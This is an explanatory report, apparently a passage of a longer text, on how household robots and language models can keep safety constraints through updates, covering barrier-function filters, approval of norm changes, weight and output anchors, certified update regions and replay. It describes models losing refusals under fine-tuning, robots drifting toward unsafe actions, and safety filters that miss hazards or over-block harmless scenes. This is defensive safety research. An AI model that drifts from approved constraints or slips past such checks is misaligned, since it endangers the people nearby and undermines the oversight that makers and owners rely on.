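Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and k sets how early the filter intervenes. If k is 1 per second and the toddler stands still, the robot may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 0.8 metres away, but at no more than 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.4 metres away, and it must stop at 0.3 metres. If the policy outputs a steady 0.4 metres per second, the filter does nothing until the distance falls to 0.7 metres and then slows the robot.

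The same formula works if the toddler moves. Suppose the toddler is 0.5 metres away and walking towards the robot at 0.3 metres per second. The gap may close at only 0.2 metres per second, so the filter makes the robot back away at 0.1 metres per second. The filter picks the command closest to the policy's original command among those that satisfy the condition. *VLSA* simplifies the shapes of the gripper and the obstacles to ellipsoids. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes control barrier functions as fast to compute and minimally invasive.

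The filter's protection holds however much the policy drifts, as long as the distance it uses is correct. If the camera software places a toddler 20 centimetres too far away, a robot meant to stop 30 centimetres from the child will stop at 10. A filter that shares its camera software with the learner can therefore fail when the learner's perception changes. The filter also can't help if a wall behind the robot leaves it no room to back away.

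Filters are much less developed for judgements about meaning. *From Words to Safety* (2025) reports that existing filters mainly enforce fixed limits, above all on collisions, while a robot's failures with people often depend on the situation and on what those people want. Sensors can't measure whether a cupboard is a bad place for medicine, but once a person has made that judgement, a simple rule can enforce it. Chang and colleagues' software treats two objects as next to each other if they are within 10 centimetres. But somebody has to think of each dangerous combination, and the robot has to recognise the medicine bottle. The general models that Chang and colleagues tested did worst on these poisoning hazards, causing harm 61% of the time and mentioning the danger in only 8% of runs.

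The stove rule falls in between. A switch that cuts the stove's power whenever a sensor detects no one in the kitchen would enforce the rule literally, whatever the robot had learned. But it would leave the stove on when the only person there was a toddler or an owner asleep in a chair.

Researchers are trying to build safety filters that take instructions in words. *From Words to Safety* describes software that fits a spoken rule into one of several prepared templates and then finds the objects the rule mentions. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports simulated tests with rules such as avoiding a milk box and a wine bottle, or picking up coloured blocks in a set order. Both systems are still far from handling an open-ended rule such as "don't leave anything where the baby could get hurt".

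A vision-language model can act as a filter for such rules, but the one Chen and colleagues tried blocked a third of the harmless scenes in the fire category and missed every hazard to property. It also updated its output only about every 20 steps, so someone could leave the kitchen between checks. A maker could use a barrier function for distances and a switch for the stove, and leave the remaining rules to trained refusals and a vision-language model.

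### When people want the robot's norms to change

All this assumes the maker knows in advance what should stay fixed. Some roboticists think a robot should work out much of this from the people around it. Rolf, Crook and Steil have proposed a roadmap for robots that learn norms from social feedback. The University of Oxford's *From social interaction to ethical AI*, the abstract of a talk on the roadmap, argues that designers can't vet a machine that changes through contact with people the way they vet an ordinary product, and that people disagree about the hard moral dilemmas that much of the debate has concentrated on. On this view, it would be better for a machine to find out what people accept and adjust to their reactions. The World Economic Forum's *When AI gets a body* (2025) lists signals it could use, such as smiles, frowns, raised voices and people stepping away.

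In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues propose a more controlled version. Researchers first study which norms a community holds, then build a robot that can learn them, and then repeatedly ask the community whether the robot complies.

Critics reply that a norm is only what people expect of one another, and those expectations may not be good for them. A robot trained on old children's stories could pick up parenting norms that families have since dropped. Norms can also change within weeks, as handshaking did during the COVID-19 pandemic. A robot can't easily tell whether the first person to break a norm is being rude or starting a change.

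Majority pressure is another problem. If 51% of a community want a robot to follow a norm and 49% don't, almost half the people it serves will think it behaves badly if it goes with the majority. The apparent majority may not exist, either. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that many students who disliked heavy drinking wrongly believed that other students approved of it. A robot that learned from what such a group does would copy a norm that many members privately reject, and could make the norm look more popular than it is.

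Robots also influence the people they learn from. Some long-term users of voice assistants have reportedly started giving other people blunt commands. Similarly, a family may get used to a robot leaving pots simmering and stop frowning when it does. If the family's reactions were the only standard, the robot would pass every check even as its behavior and the family's expectations drifted together. An approved baseline avoids this because it doesn't change with the family's habits.

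Social feedback is a good way to learn preferences, since a frown is strong evidence that the soup is too salty or the robot is standing too close. It is a poor guide to rare hazards, because people are nearly always happy with the dinner even when the robot has left the pot unattended. Protected behaviours sometimes need to change, for example when the household replaces its gas stove with one that switches itself off, but someone should make that change deliberately, after assessing the hazard.

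The people giving the feedback may also not be the ones at risk. Vallor and Bekey (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots*, point out that Tesla's customers chose to try its autopilot, but the pedestrians around them had not agreed to the trial. They ask whether a robot medic may practise on real disaster victims if this could save many more people later. A utilitarian might accept this, they write, while a Kantian would call it fundamentally immoral. They also warn that keeping learning machines out of driving and medicine has a downside, because human error does great harm there. For the kitchen robot, the equivalent of the pedestrian is the neighbour upstairs, who never sees the robot and so can't give it feedback.

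Vallor and Bekey argue that, ideally, developers would release a learning system only when it fails markedly less often in controlled tests than an average person would. This is a sensible condition for release, but if a robot keeps learning, each later version would have to meet it too.

### Who may approve a change

Vallor and Bekey ask who should be responsible for safeguards. Their candidates include lawmakers, manufacturers, individual scientists and programmers, consumer groups and insurers, but they call for a public discussion rather than choosing among them. For a household robot, the main candidates are its user, its owner, its maker and a public authority.

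Anyone in the kitchen should be able to change tonight's menu or stop the robot, but a visiting child should not be able to relax the stove rule. The owner knows the home best and may be entitled to accept some risks to themselves, a kind of case that Alt's tests deliberately left out. But an owner who permits unattended cooking is also accepting a risk on behalf of the toddler and the neighbour upstairs.

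The maker can test a change far more thoroughly than a family can. It also has a commercial interest in annoying its customers less, and may make the robot bolder for that reason, as Waymo did with its cars. A public authority can protect neighbours and visitors, who have no contract covering the robot. But it can't judge what suits each home, and its rules will usually lag behind the software.

In one workable division, the authority would set minimum protections that nobody in the home could switch off. The maker would propose and test any change to the remaining protected behaviours, and the owner would have to agree to it. Users would control preferences. Loosening a constraint would take more approvals than tightening one.

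Tightening a constraint can also do harm. Suppose a woman buys the robot for her elderly father and tells it never to let him use the stove. The robot becomes safer by every test in this section, but he can no longer cook in his own kitchen. A constraint that restricts a person should require that person's agreement, unless there is a strong reason to proceed without it.

Temporary exceptions need their own rules. Alt argues that these should specify who may override a safeguard and what an override must include, such as an explicit acknowledgement of the specific hazard. "I'm only next door" would not be enough. "I know the pot could catch fire, and I'm watching it through the hatch" might be, if the speaker has the authority. Even then, the robot should record the permission as an exception for that evening, not as an ordinary success to repeat.

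Nguyen and colleagues report that verifying updates to humanoid robots is gradually moving from human supervisors to world models, which are learned simulators that predict an action's results. A world model might estimate whether a new cooking module makes a fire more likely, but it can't determine whether the father's wish to cook should outweigh his daughter's worry.

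## Anchoring: keeping updates close to the approved behaviour

Once a maker has decided which behaviours to protect, it can limit how far each update takes the robot from its approved baseline. In the two-weight example, four small updates were enough to make the robot light a burner in an empty kitchen, because nothing in the loss penalised the change. An anchor restricts such changes by penalising changes to the weights, penalising changes in what the robot does, or setting a hard limit that no update may cross.

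### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets some weights move more freely than others. Training minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ ½ λ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the loss on the new task, θᵢ is one of the weights, and θᵢ* is its value in the approved version. Fᵢ is the importance of that weight, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. The penalty keeps important weights close to their approved values and lets the rest change more freely.

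To measure importance, the developer runs the approved policy on N sampled situations and calculates an approximation of the *Fisher information*:

Fᵢ ≈ (1/N) Σₙ (∂ log p(yₙ | xₙ; θ*) / ∂θᵢ)²

Here xₙ is what the robot senses, yₙ is its action, and p is the probability that the policy gives to that action. A weight scores highly if a slight change in it would greatly change that probability. F is an average over the sampled situations, so the anchor can fail to protect a constraint that rarely comes up in them.

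In the two-weight robot, let θ be the distance that w₁ has moved from its approved value of 1. The soup recordings pull θ from 0 towards 1 with the loss ½(θ − 1)², and the anchor adds ½λFθ². The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

(θ − 1) + λFθ = 0, so θ = 1 / (1 + λF)

With λ = 9 and F = 1, the weight settles at 0.10. The robot's score in an empty kitchen rises only from −0.50 to −0.40, and it still waits. For simplicity, this example counts only the weight's importance for the stove rule. If one in ten of the sampled evenings had an empty kitchen, F would be 0.1 and the weight would settle at 0.53. The empty-kitchen score would then be +0.03, and the robot would light the burner. If one evening in 1,000 had an empty kitchen, the weight would reach 0.99, almost the same as with no anchor.

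Raising λ to 90 would bring the weight back to 0.10, but it would also stiffen every other spring. A weight with an importance of 1 could then move only about a hundredth of the way towards what a new task needs. It is better to give a rare constraint its own data. The developer can measure importance separately on scenes built to test the stove rule, where F is 1 again, and add the result to the general estimate.

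### Penalising changes in behaviour

An output anchor compares what the two policies do:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + β × average over situations of KL(π_new ‖ π_approved)

β sets the strength of this anchor. KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how differently two policies spread probability over the possible actions. For each action, it multiplies the new policy's probability by the logarithm of the ratio between the new and approved probabilities, then adds up the results.

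The order of the two policies affects the divergence. If the approved policy turns the knob in an empty kitchen with a probability of 0.001 and the new policy does so with a probability of 0.5, the divergence is 2.76 in the order shown and 0.69 with the policies swapped. If the approved probability were one in a million, the first figure would rise to 6.2 while the second would stay at 0.69. The order shown, which researchers call reverse KL, suits prohibitions because it heavily penalises the new policy for actions that the approved policy almost never took. It penalises dropped habits much less. If the approved robot looked round the kitchen one time in ten and the new one never does, the penalty is 0.11.

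*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) includes a recipe of this kind for language models. The developer freezes a copy of the original model as a teacher. The model in training answers a prompt that puts pressure on it, and the teacher scores each piece of that answer after being given the same request without the pressure. Training then reduces the reverse KL divergence between the two models. For the kitchen robot, the pressure might be an owner calling "I'm only next door", while the teacher is given only the instruction to heat the stock. Because the model in training writes the answers, the comparison covers the situations it gets into. According to the recipe's summary of earlier research, this approach preserves general abilities far better than fine-tuning on fixed examples.

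An output anchor can also allow changes that a weight anchor would block. If it penalises changes in the two-weight robot's empty-kitchen score, training can reach the weights that satisfy both goals, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −2.5. With the weight anchor at λF = 9, the robot's cooking score rises only from 1 to 1.10, so the owner would hardly notice the improvement. But with the output anchor, training reaches the better solution only if the comparison includes empty kitchens. The output anchor also requires a second copy of the network or a record of its outputs, which is easier to provide in a training centre than on a robot.

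### Limiting the size of each update

A *trust region* is a limit on how much a policy may change in one update. The most common version is in PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used method of reinforcement learning. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, give its objective as the average of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here r is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's, and A measures how much better the action turned out than expected. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a good action by more than a fifth in one update does not increase the objective any further. This clipping keeps training stable, but because PPO's "old policy" is the version from just before the update, it does not keep the robot close to its approved baseline.

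A hard limit on the weights does. After every training step, software moves any weight that has left its permitted range back to the edge:

θᵢ ← clip(θᵢ, θᵢ* − αᵢ, θᵢ* + αᵢ)

A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, but it can't push a weight past this limit. It is hard to choose the widths αᵢ so that every policy inside the limits still obeys the constraint.

### A test on a real robot arm

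In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested EWC on a physical KUKA arm. They first trained a policy in a simulator that varied joint behaviour and sensor noise over wide ranges. They then saved the policy's weights, measured their importance in the same simulator, and continued training on the real arm with λ = 1. The policy network had two hidden layers of 64 units and fewer than 5,000 weights, while OpenVLA has over a million times as many.

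In the main task, the arm used two joints to reach a target and stay there. An attempt ended early if a joint turned too far. The arm practised on four targets in turn, with 100 attempts at each. Josifovski and colleagues trained it with and without the anchor, and with and without a separate cost signal for breaking the joint limits.

Without the cost signal, the arm learned to speed up, overshoot the target and hit its limits, and it did not recover. The anchor did not prevent this. With the cost signal, the arm stayed within its limits on average, with or without the anchor. The anchor helped by preserving performance on the targets that the arm was not practising. Only the combination of anchor and cost signal beat the starting policy across all four targets.

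However, the combination adapted more slowly, especially where the starting policy performed badly. As the formula predicts, the more important a weight in the last layer was, the less it changed. There was no such relationship without the anchor.

Josifovski and colleagues also taught the arm to grasp a small box without hitting its stand. After 100 practice attempts, the success rate on the real arm rose from 20% to 60%, and the average safety cost fell to zero. They compared the adapted policy only with the unadapted one, so this result doesn't show what the anchor contributed. The figures come from just five training runs, with the box in one position.

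The method assumes that real conditions stay within the range the simulator covered, and it cannot detect when they don't. A kitchen robot could encounter a type of stove that its makers never simulated, and the importance estimates would give no particular protection to its behaviour around that stove.

### Anchors in a changing simulated world

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, compared more methods, all in simulation. In two of their tests, a running robot has to stay below a speed limit while the experimenters remove and restore its legs every million steps. The robot resembles half a cheetah in one test and an ant in the other. In the third test, a robot arm turns off a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer without tipping over a mug of coffee.

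The table shows four of the methods. PPO learns from reward alone. CPO, a safe-learning method, also limits the expected cost of violations when it updates the policy. Safe EWC applies EWC while training on the reward minus five times the cost. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Method | Cheetah: steps over the speed limit | Ant: steps over the speed limit | Arm: tasks completed | Arm: total tilt of the mug (degrees, summed over steps) |
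|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,368 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 6,423 | 11,062 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 496 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |

Adding EWC to PPO slightly reduced violations for the cheetah and increased them for the ant and the arm. Results varied so much between runs that these changes may be due to chance, but EWC clearly did not make the robots safe. PPO does not account for the speed limit or the mug, so its policies had never learned either constraint and EWC had none to preserve.

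CPO learned the constraint about the mug, but its violations jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, even though the rule was the same for both. They jumped again when the arm returned to the button task. Safe EWC avoided these jumps but completed only 14% of its tasks, which Coursey and colleagues attribute to the cost penalty in its reward. This low completion rate may explain part of its good safety record, since an arm that rarely gets anything done has fewer chances to knock over a mug.

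Coursey and colleagues also tried to make the importance measure account for safety. They divided each sample's contribution to F by one plus the sample's cost. This left the weights behind unsafe actions freer to change, but it added no incentive to learn safer ones. The cheetah still exceeded the speed limit on 6,294 steps, about as often as with ordinary EWC.

The position of the cost penalty also mattered. When it was added directly to the loss instead of subtracted from the reward, the cheetah's violations rose from 393 to 6,423, exactly the same as for EWC with no penalty. This is probably because the recorded cost did not depend on the weights, so adding it to the loss did not affect how training changed them.

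They measured importance only on the final episode of each task. This is adequate for a speed limit that applies at every step or a mug that is always on the table. But on a household robot, this method would assign no importance to the stove rule unless the kitchen was empty during that episode.

The study makes other assumptions that a home would not meet. The software is told when one task ends and the next begins, and the changes are abrupt, whereas a household changes gradually and without announcement. The constraints are also soft, meaning that a policy only has to satisfy them on average. A robot could therefore meet a limit on unattended burners and still leave one on that starts a fire.

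### Updates that come with a proof

A common objection to weight anchors is that close weights do not ensure similar behaviour. In the two-weight robot, moving one weight by half a unit is enough to reverse a decision. In a large network, a constraint may depend on a few sensitive directions, as Springer and colleagues found, and a short step along one of them can do more damage than a long step in another direction. In EWC, F is meant to account for this, but it measures importance only at the approved weights, and the estimate becomes less reliable as the weights move away.

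One response is to prove that a whole region of weights is safe. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) starts with a rule that labels every action in every situation as safe or unsafe. Software lists the situations in which at least one action is unsafe. It then widens the range allowed for each weight as long as it can prove that every combination of weights within the ranges leads to a safe action in all of those situations. The robot can then learn by any gradient-based method, provided the software clips the weights to those ranges after each update.

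The proof uses *interval bound propagation*, which passes ranges instead of single numbers through the network to find the worst possible output. For the two-weight robot, the score in an empty kitchen is w₁ + w₂, which starts at −0.5. If each weight may move by up to α, the highest possible score is −0.5 + 2α, so the robot is certain to wait as long as α is below 0.25.

The same example shows how cautious the method is. With those ranges, the cooking score can't rise above 1.25. The ideal pair, 2 and −2.5, obeys the stove rule but lies far outside the ranges, because setting a separate range for each weight can't capture the condition that w₁ may rise only if w₂ falls.

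For a network that chooses among several actions, SafeAdapt checks that the combined probability of the M safe actions exceeds M/(1 + M). With three safe actions and one unsafe action, the threshold is 75%. If the total exceeds that, at least one safe action has a probability above 25% and the unsafe action has a probability below 25%, so a robot that always takes its most probable action will choose a safe one.

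Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in Frozen Lake, a small game in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. They trained an agent on one layout, retrained it on another, and then returned it to the first. On a grid of 16 squares, an agent with no anchor chose safely in 88% of the dangerous situations, but only 10% of its runs were free of accidents, because the situations it got wrong lay on its usual route. With EWC at λ = 5,000, the figures were 94% and 60%. With SafeAdapt, both were 100%. All three agents mastered the new layout. On a grid of 64 squares, the SafeAdapt agent remained perfectly safe but solved the new layout only 88% of the time, while the other two always solved it.

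In a second game, the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. After retraining without an anchor, it would have acted unsafely in 7% of the dangerous situations. The test runs didn't reveal this because the agent never reached those situations, and so never picked up a poisoned apple. SafeAdapt removed these hidden failures, but its proof covers only the safety constraint, and the agent's score on the original task still fell from 1.96 to 0.91.

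The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

- The situations and actions are finite in number, so that software can list them all.
- Every dangerous situation offers at least one safe action.
- The approved policy already passes the safety check.
- The robot always takes the action that it rates highest.

The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units in Frozen Lake and 256 in the apple game. A household robot with cameras and continuous movements would not meet the first assumption. The labels also show only whether an action can lead to an unsafe state at the next step, but a pot left to simmer may become dangerous an hour later.

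CertAlign, a related method, aims to preserve more than a constraint. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli confine updates to a subspace of the weights in which any policy provably keeps its earlier behaviour. They tested the method in Frozen Lake and in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, both of which are very different from a kitchen. Of the methods they compared, only CertAlign preserved the earlier behaviour both provably and in practice, and it could still learn something new. A lander's position varies continuously, so nobody can list every situation it might meet, and a proof presumably covers only a selected set of them.

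Both methods belong to a line of work on certified regions that Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, developed for ordinary classification tasks. Their framework replaces the complete list of situations with a random sample and adds a margin for sampling error. For a failure rate between 0 and 1, the margin is

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

where N is the number of samples and β is now the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 100 empty-kitchen scenes and a β of 5%, the margin is 12 percentage points. Even if every policy in the region passed every scene, the maker could certify only that the unsafe rate was below 12%. Getting that figure down to 1% would take about 15,000 scenes.

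The scenes must also be a random sample of the situations that the guarantee covers. If a maker samples from all household evenings, good results in occupied kitchens could hide a complete failure in empty ones. A constraint that rarely applies therefore needs its own sample here too, and its own certificate.

Large networks are also a problem because the calculated ranges become looser with each layer, so the permitted changes to the early layers of a deep network shrink almost to nothing. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified small image networks in full. For a larger image network and for language models, they froze the main network during later learning and updated only a final layer. A robot maker could do the same, but a final layer may have too little capacity to learn a new physical skill.

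### Preserved mistakes and slower learning

An anchor preserves whatever the approved version does, including its mistakes. *CFA* (2026), which presents a method for anchoring models during reinforcement learning, states that the method constrains drift but does not check whether the original behaviour was safe. The same is true of every method that ties a model to a reference version. For example, after training on safe tasks alone, the π0 policy in HazardArena completed a third of the hazardous tasks. Anchoring the policy at that point would have helped to preserve this behaviour.

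Anchoring preserves bad behaviour as well as good, so developers should test a policy before anchoring updates to it. SafeAdapt enforces this order by stopping when a policy fails its safety check, because it finds no permitted region around that policy. But it can check only the hazards that someone has labelled. If nobody labelled a toddler near a deep fryer as a hazard, the robot will keep its approved behaviour there, whether or not that behaviour is safe.

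CFA can build its comparison set entirely from synthetic noise, so a maker would not need to store recordings of people's homes. But noise probably would not protect something as specific as the stove rule, because it includes no examples of empty kitchens.

Anchors can also slow useful learning, as they did on the KUKA arm, although adding EWC to PPO barely changed the simulated arm's completion rate. A home robot that learns more slowly might keep burning the rice for weeks after its owner has shown it what to do. A developer can reduce λ, but this weakens the protection. A more promising approach is to leave free the weights that the robot will need for later tasks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a small amount of data from the next task to choose these weights. In a test with handwritten digits, this raised accuracy on the next task from 20% to 73%, while the certificate for the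 earlier task still held. A maker that knows its robots will soon learn to use a new oven could choose which weights to leave free in the same way.

Weight anchors have practical advantages that partly make up for the slower learning. *Beyond Static Models* compares methods and reports that this type needs little storage, works without old data, and adds no delay when the model runs. All three advantages help a robot with a small computer and private recordings.

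### Fixed and moving anchors

Anchoring each new version to the previous one can let a constraint gradually disappear. Suppose the makers retrain the two-weight robot on soup evenings every month with λ = 9 and F = 1. If they always anchor it to the approved version, θ stays at 0.10. If they anchor it to last month's version, each retraining moves θ a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. The table shows the robot's score in an empty kitchen. The robot lights the burner if the score is above zero.

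| Retraining round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored to the approved version | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Anchored to the previous version | −0.40 | −0.31 | −0.23 | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.03 | +0.02 |

Both robots look the same after the first round. With the moving anchor, each later change is smaller than the last, so a check that compares each version only with its predecessor wouldn't raise an alarm.

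PPO's trust region moves in the same way. If an action starts with a probability of 1% and each update raises that probability by a fifth, it reaches 38% after 20 updates. Safe EWC combines this moving reference with fixed ones. PPO compares the policy against a version that changes at every update, while EWC keeps the weights saved after each earlier task as permanent anchors. The oldest anchor continues to limit drift, but the penalties add up as the number of tasks grows and make it increasingly hard for the robot to learn.

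The same choice arises when people measure a robot's progress. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, recommends that an evaluator outside the robot's control judge successive versions. When that evaluator adds new tests, it should either retest the older versions or compare all versions on a fixed subset of tests.

A fixed anchor can become outdated, for example when the household replaces its gas stove or the robot gets a new hand. The maker then has to replace the anchor deliberately, after comparing the new version with the original approved baseline as well as last month's robot. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose a stricter method, in which the maker keeps the certified region for every earlier task and allows updates only where all these regions overlap. The robot can't drift out of the first region however many updates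 it receives, but each new task may leave it less room to learn the next.

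## Replay: practising old constraints while learning new tasks

Anchoring limits how far an update can move a robot from its approved baseline. With replay, the developer instead mixes old examples into the new training data, so the loss rises if the robot starts to lose an old constraint. In the two-weight robot, soup recordings alone never changed w₂, the weight that encodes the stove rule, but an empty-kitchen example did.

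### Filling the store

The developer first decides what to keep. An example of the stove rule needs the camera images, the instruction and the right response, which is to leave the knob alone. The approved version's own output is also worth saving, because it records how firmly that version declined. As in the paired test scenes, each refusal should be paired with an example in which the owner is in the room and the right response is to cook. Gao and colleagues suggest sorting recordings made after release into successes, failures, warnings, human takeovers and recoveries. They expect the main difficulty to be judging which experiences are worth learning from, rather than collecting enough of them.

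Some examples should begin in the middle of a task. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) points out that a test that always starts at the beginning of a task can miss the states a robot reaches halfway through. A replay store can miss them too. If the kitchen robot has only practised declining at the start, it has no example of what to do when its owner walks out while the robot's hand is on the knob.

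The developer should then choose candidates that vary in the light, the cookware, the wording of the request and the reason the room is empty, because fifty recordings of one pot on one stove add little to the first. Many replay systems also discard the oldest examples when the store fills up. Examples of the stove rule would be among the first discarded, since the robot learned it before release. Examples of protected behaviours therefore need a reserved section of the store, where examples from new tasks can't replace them.

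### Reserving places in each batch

Training programs process examples in small groups called batches. Suppose the helper's makers use batches of 32, with 24 new recordings and 8 old examples, and an update takes 500 batches. If the program picks the old examples at random, the number that show an empty kitchen depends on how common such scenes are among the stored examples.

| Share of the store showing an empty kitchen | Batches that include one, random choice | Total in 500 batches, random choice | Total with one reserved place per batch |
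|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 40 | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 4 | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 0.4 | 500 |

In the middle row, the robot practises the stove rule about once every 125 batches. If each batch reserves one place for an empty kitchen and another for the matching occupied kitchen, the robot practises the rule in every batch, however rare the scene is.

Practising an old constraint in every batch may still not be enough. Suppose each batch for the two-weight robot contains one empty-kitchen example (with a target score of −0.5) and 31 soup examples. The robot's empty-kitchen score rises above zero at the fourth update, as it did without replay, and stays there until the 114th. With ten empty-kitchen examples in each batch, the score never rises above −0.05. Both versions eventually reach the weights that satisfy both goals, but the first would light burners in empty kitchens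 for most of that training. A robot should therefore keep acting on its old weights until training is complete and the new weights have been tested. Instead of adding more reserved examples, the developer can also make each one count for more in the loss.

### What replay preserves in language models

The most direct evidence that replay protects constraints comes from language models. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated the loss of safety during fine-tuning as ordinary forgetting and tested six methods designed to prevent forgetting. They first trained LLaMA2-7B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked similar. They then fine-tuned it to solve maths problems, judge whether film reviews were positive, or write Python code.

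Three of the methods keep a store of safety examples, equal in size to 5% of the new task's data:

- Dark Experience Replay (DER) saves the safe model's raw output scores for each stored request and penalises later versions for departing from them.
- Refresh Learning replays the stored requests with their refusals, but before each learning step it takes a small step in the opposite direction, to stop the model from memorising.
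- A-GEM uses the stored examples as a check. If an update would raise the loss on them, it removes the part of the update that conflicts.

After the first soup update, the two-weight robot has a w₁ of 1.20 and an empty-kitchen score of −0.30. An ordinary second update would raise w₁ by 0.16, which would also raise the empty-kitchen score. A-GEM instead raises w₁ by 0.08 and lowers w₂ by 0.08, so the robot cooks more readily while its empty-kitchen score stays at −0.30.

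The other three methods store no safety examples. EWC is the weight penalty described in the section on anchoring. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the network's final-layer activity on the new task's data. MagMax merges the safety-trained and task-trained models after training, taking each weight from the model in which it changed more. The table gives unsafe rates and task scores as percentages, with the unsafe rates averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

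| Method | Unsafe: maths | Unsafe: reviews | Unsafe: code | Score: maths | Score: reviews | Score: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 24.8 | 95.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 22.0 | 94.4 | 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 87.3 | 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 22.6 | 95.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 23.8 | 92.2 | 8.5 |
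| LwF | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 20.4 | 94.5 | 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 22.8 | 90.4 | 14.6 |

The three methods that used stored examples kept the unsafe rate below 2% on every task. Alssum and colleagues recommend DER, but on this harmless data A-GEM was nearly as safe and lost less of the new skill.

DER's advantage appeared when harmful examples made up 10% of the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning then produced unsafe rates of 77% to 87%. DER kept them between 1.7% and 5.9%, while A-GEM's rose to between 6.8% and 16.6%. SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the new data, had unsafe rates of 5.8% to 7.2%, so plain replay prevented most of the damage. When harmful examples made up 30% of the maths data, DER's unsafe rate was still 4.8%.

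LwF has the advantage of needing no stored examples, but its results are hard to trust. Its unsafe rates on all three tasks are identical whether the data is clean or 10% harmful, so one set of figures may be a copying error. With 20% of the maths data harmful, its unsafe rate reached 55.6%.

The store of safety examples can be small. When a tenth of the maths data was harmful, DER's unsafe rate was 2.3% with 250 stored examples and 3.5% with only 50 (1% of the task data). DER also cut the unsafe rate on maths in two other models, from 83.7% to 7.1% in Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% in Gemma-2B.

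*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) supports the 5% figure. Training several language models on 60,000 chemistry samples raised their unsafe rate from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought it back to about 2%. The chemistry training also lowered the models' scores on two tests of their wider values, beyond refusals, and replay recovered most of that loss.

Both studies followed the safety training with only one round of new learning, so they don't show whether the same few hundred examples would still protect a constraint after a hundred updates.

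### Choosing the new examples instead

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) discard the new examples most likely to do damage and keep no safety examples. They identify the damaging examples by their large gradients, which mean that training on them would change the model a lot. In their data, these were often questions with very short answers, which clash with a safety-trained model's wordier style.

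For each batch, software drops the examples with unusually high or low loss, calculates a gradient for each remaining example, and trains the model on the one-fifth of the batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median. Bach and colleagues tested this on three language models that learned general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. The table shows unsafe rates in per cent, averaged over the four stages. The random fifth controls for the smaller amount of training.

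| Model | All examples | Random fifth | Selected fifth | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 14.1 |

The models learned the tasks about as well from the selected fifth of the examples as from all of them, and Qwen3 averaged higher, at 58.1% instead of 54.2%. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was even safer but lowered task performance by one or two points. On a second safety test, the selected fifth cut LLaMA's unsafe rate from 27.8% to 5.0%, while EWC raised it to 31.0%.

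The method requires 51% more computation, and its results varied widely. LLaMA's average of 18.3% has a standard deviation of 17.3 points, which Bach and colleagues attribute mainly to differences between the four stages. They did not compare their method with replay, and the remaining unsafe rates are too high for it to be a robot's only protection. Guo and colleagues give another reason for caution: unsafe rates stayed above 50% even after training on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety. A household robot also has few recordings to spare, and those with large gradients may show what it most needs to learn, such as how to use a new oven.

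### Practising what is fading

Ordinary replay spends as much effort on a constraint the model follows firmly as on one it is losing. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, a paper presented at the AI conference AAAI, adjust the effort to the need. Their language models learn from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. A number r measures how strongly the model favours the preferred answer compared with a reference model. The loss for each pair is

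L = −(1 − σ(r))² × log σ(r)

where σ turns r into a number between 0 and 1. The squared term is the new part. It is 0.78 when r is −2, 0.25 when r is 0, and only 0.014 when r is 2, so a pair that the model already judges correctly has almost no effect until the preference weakens.

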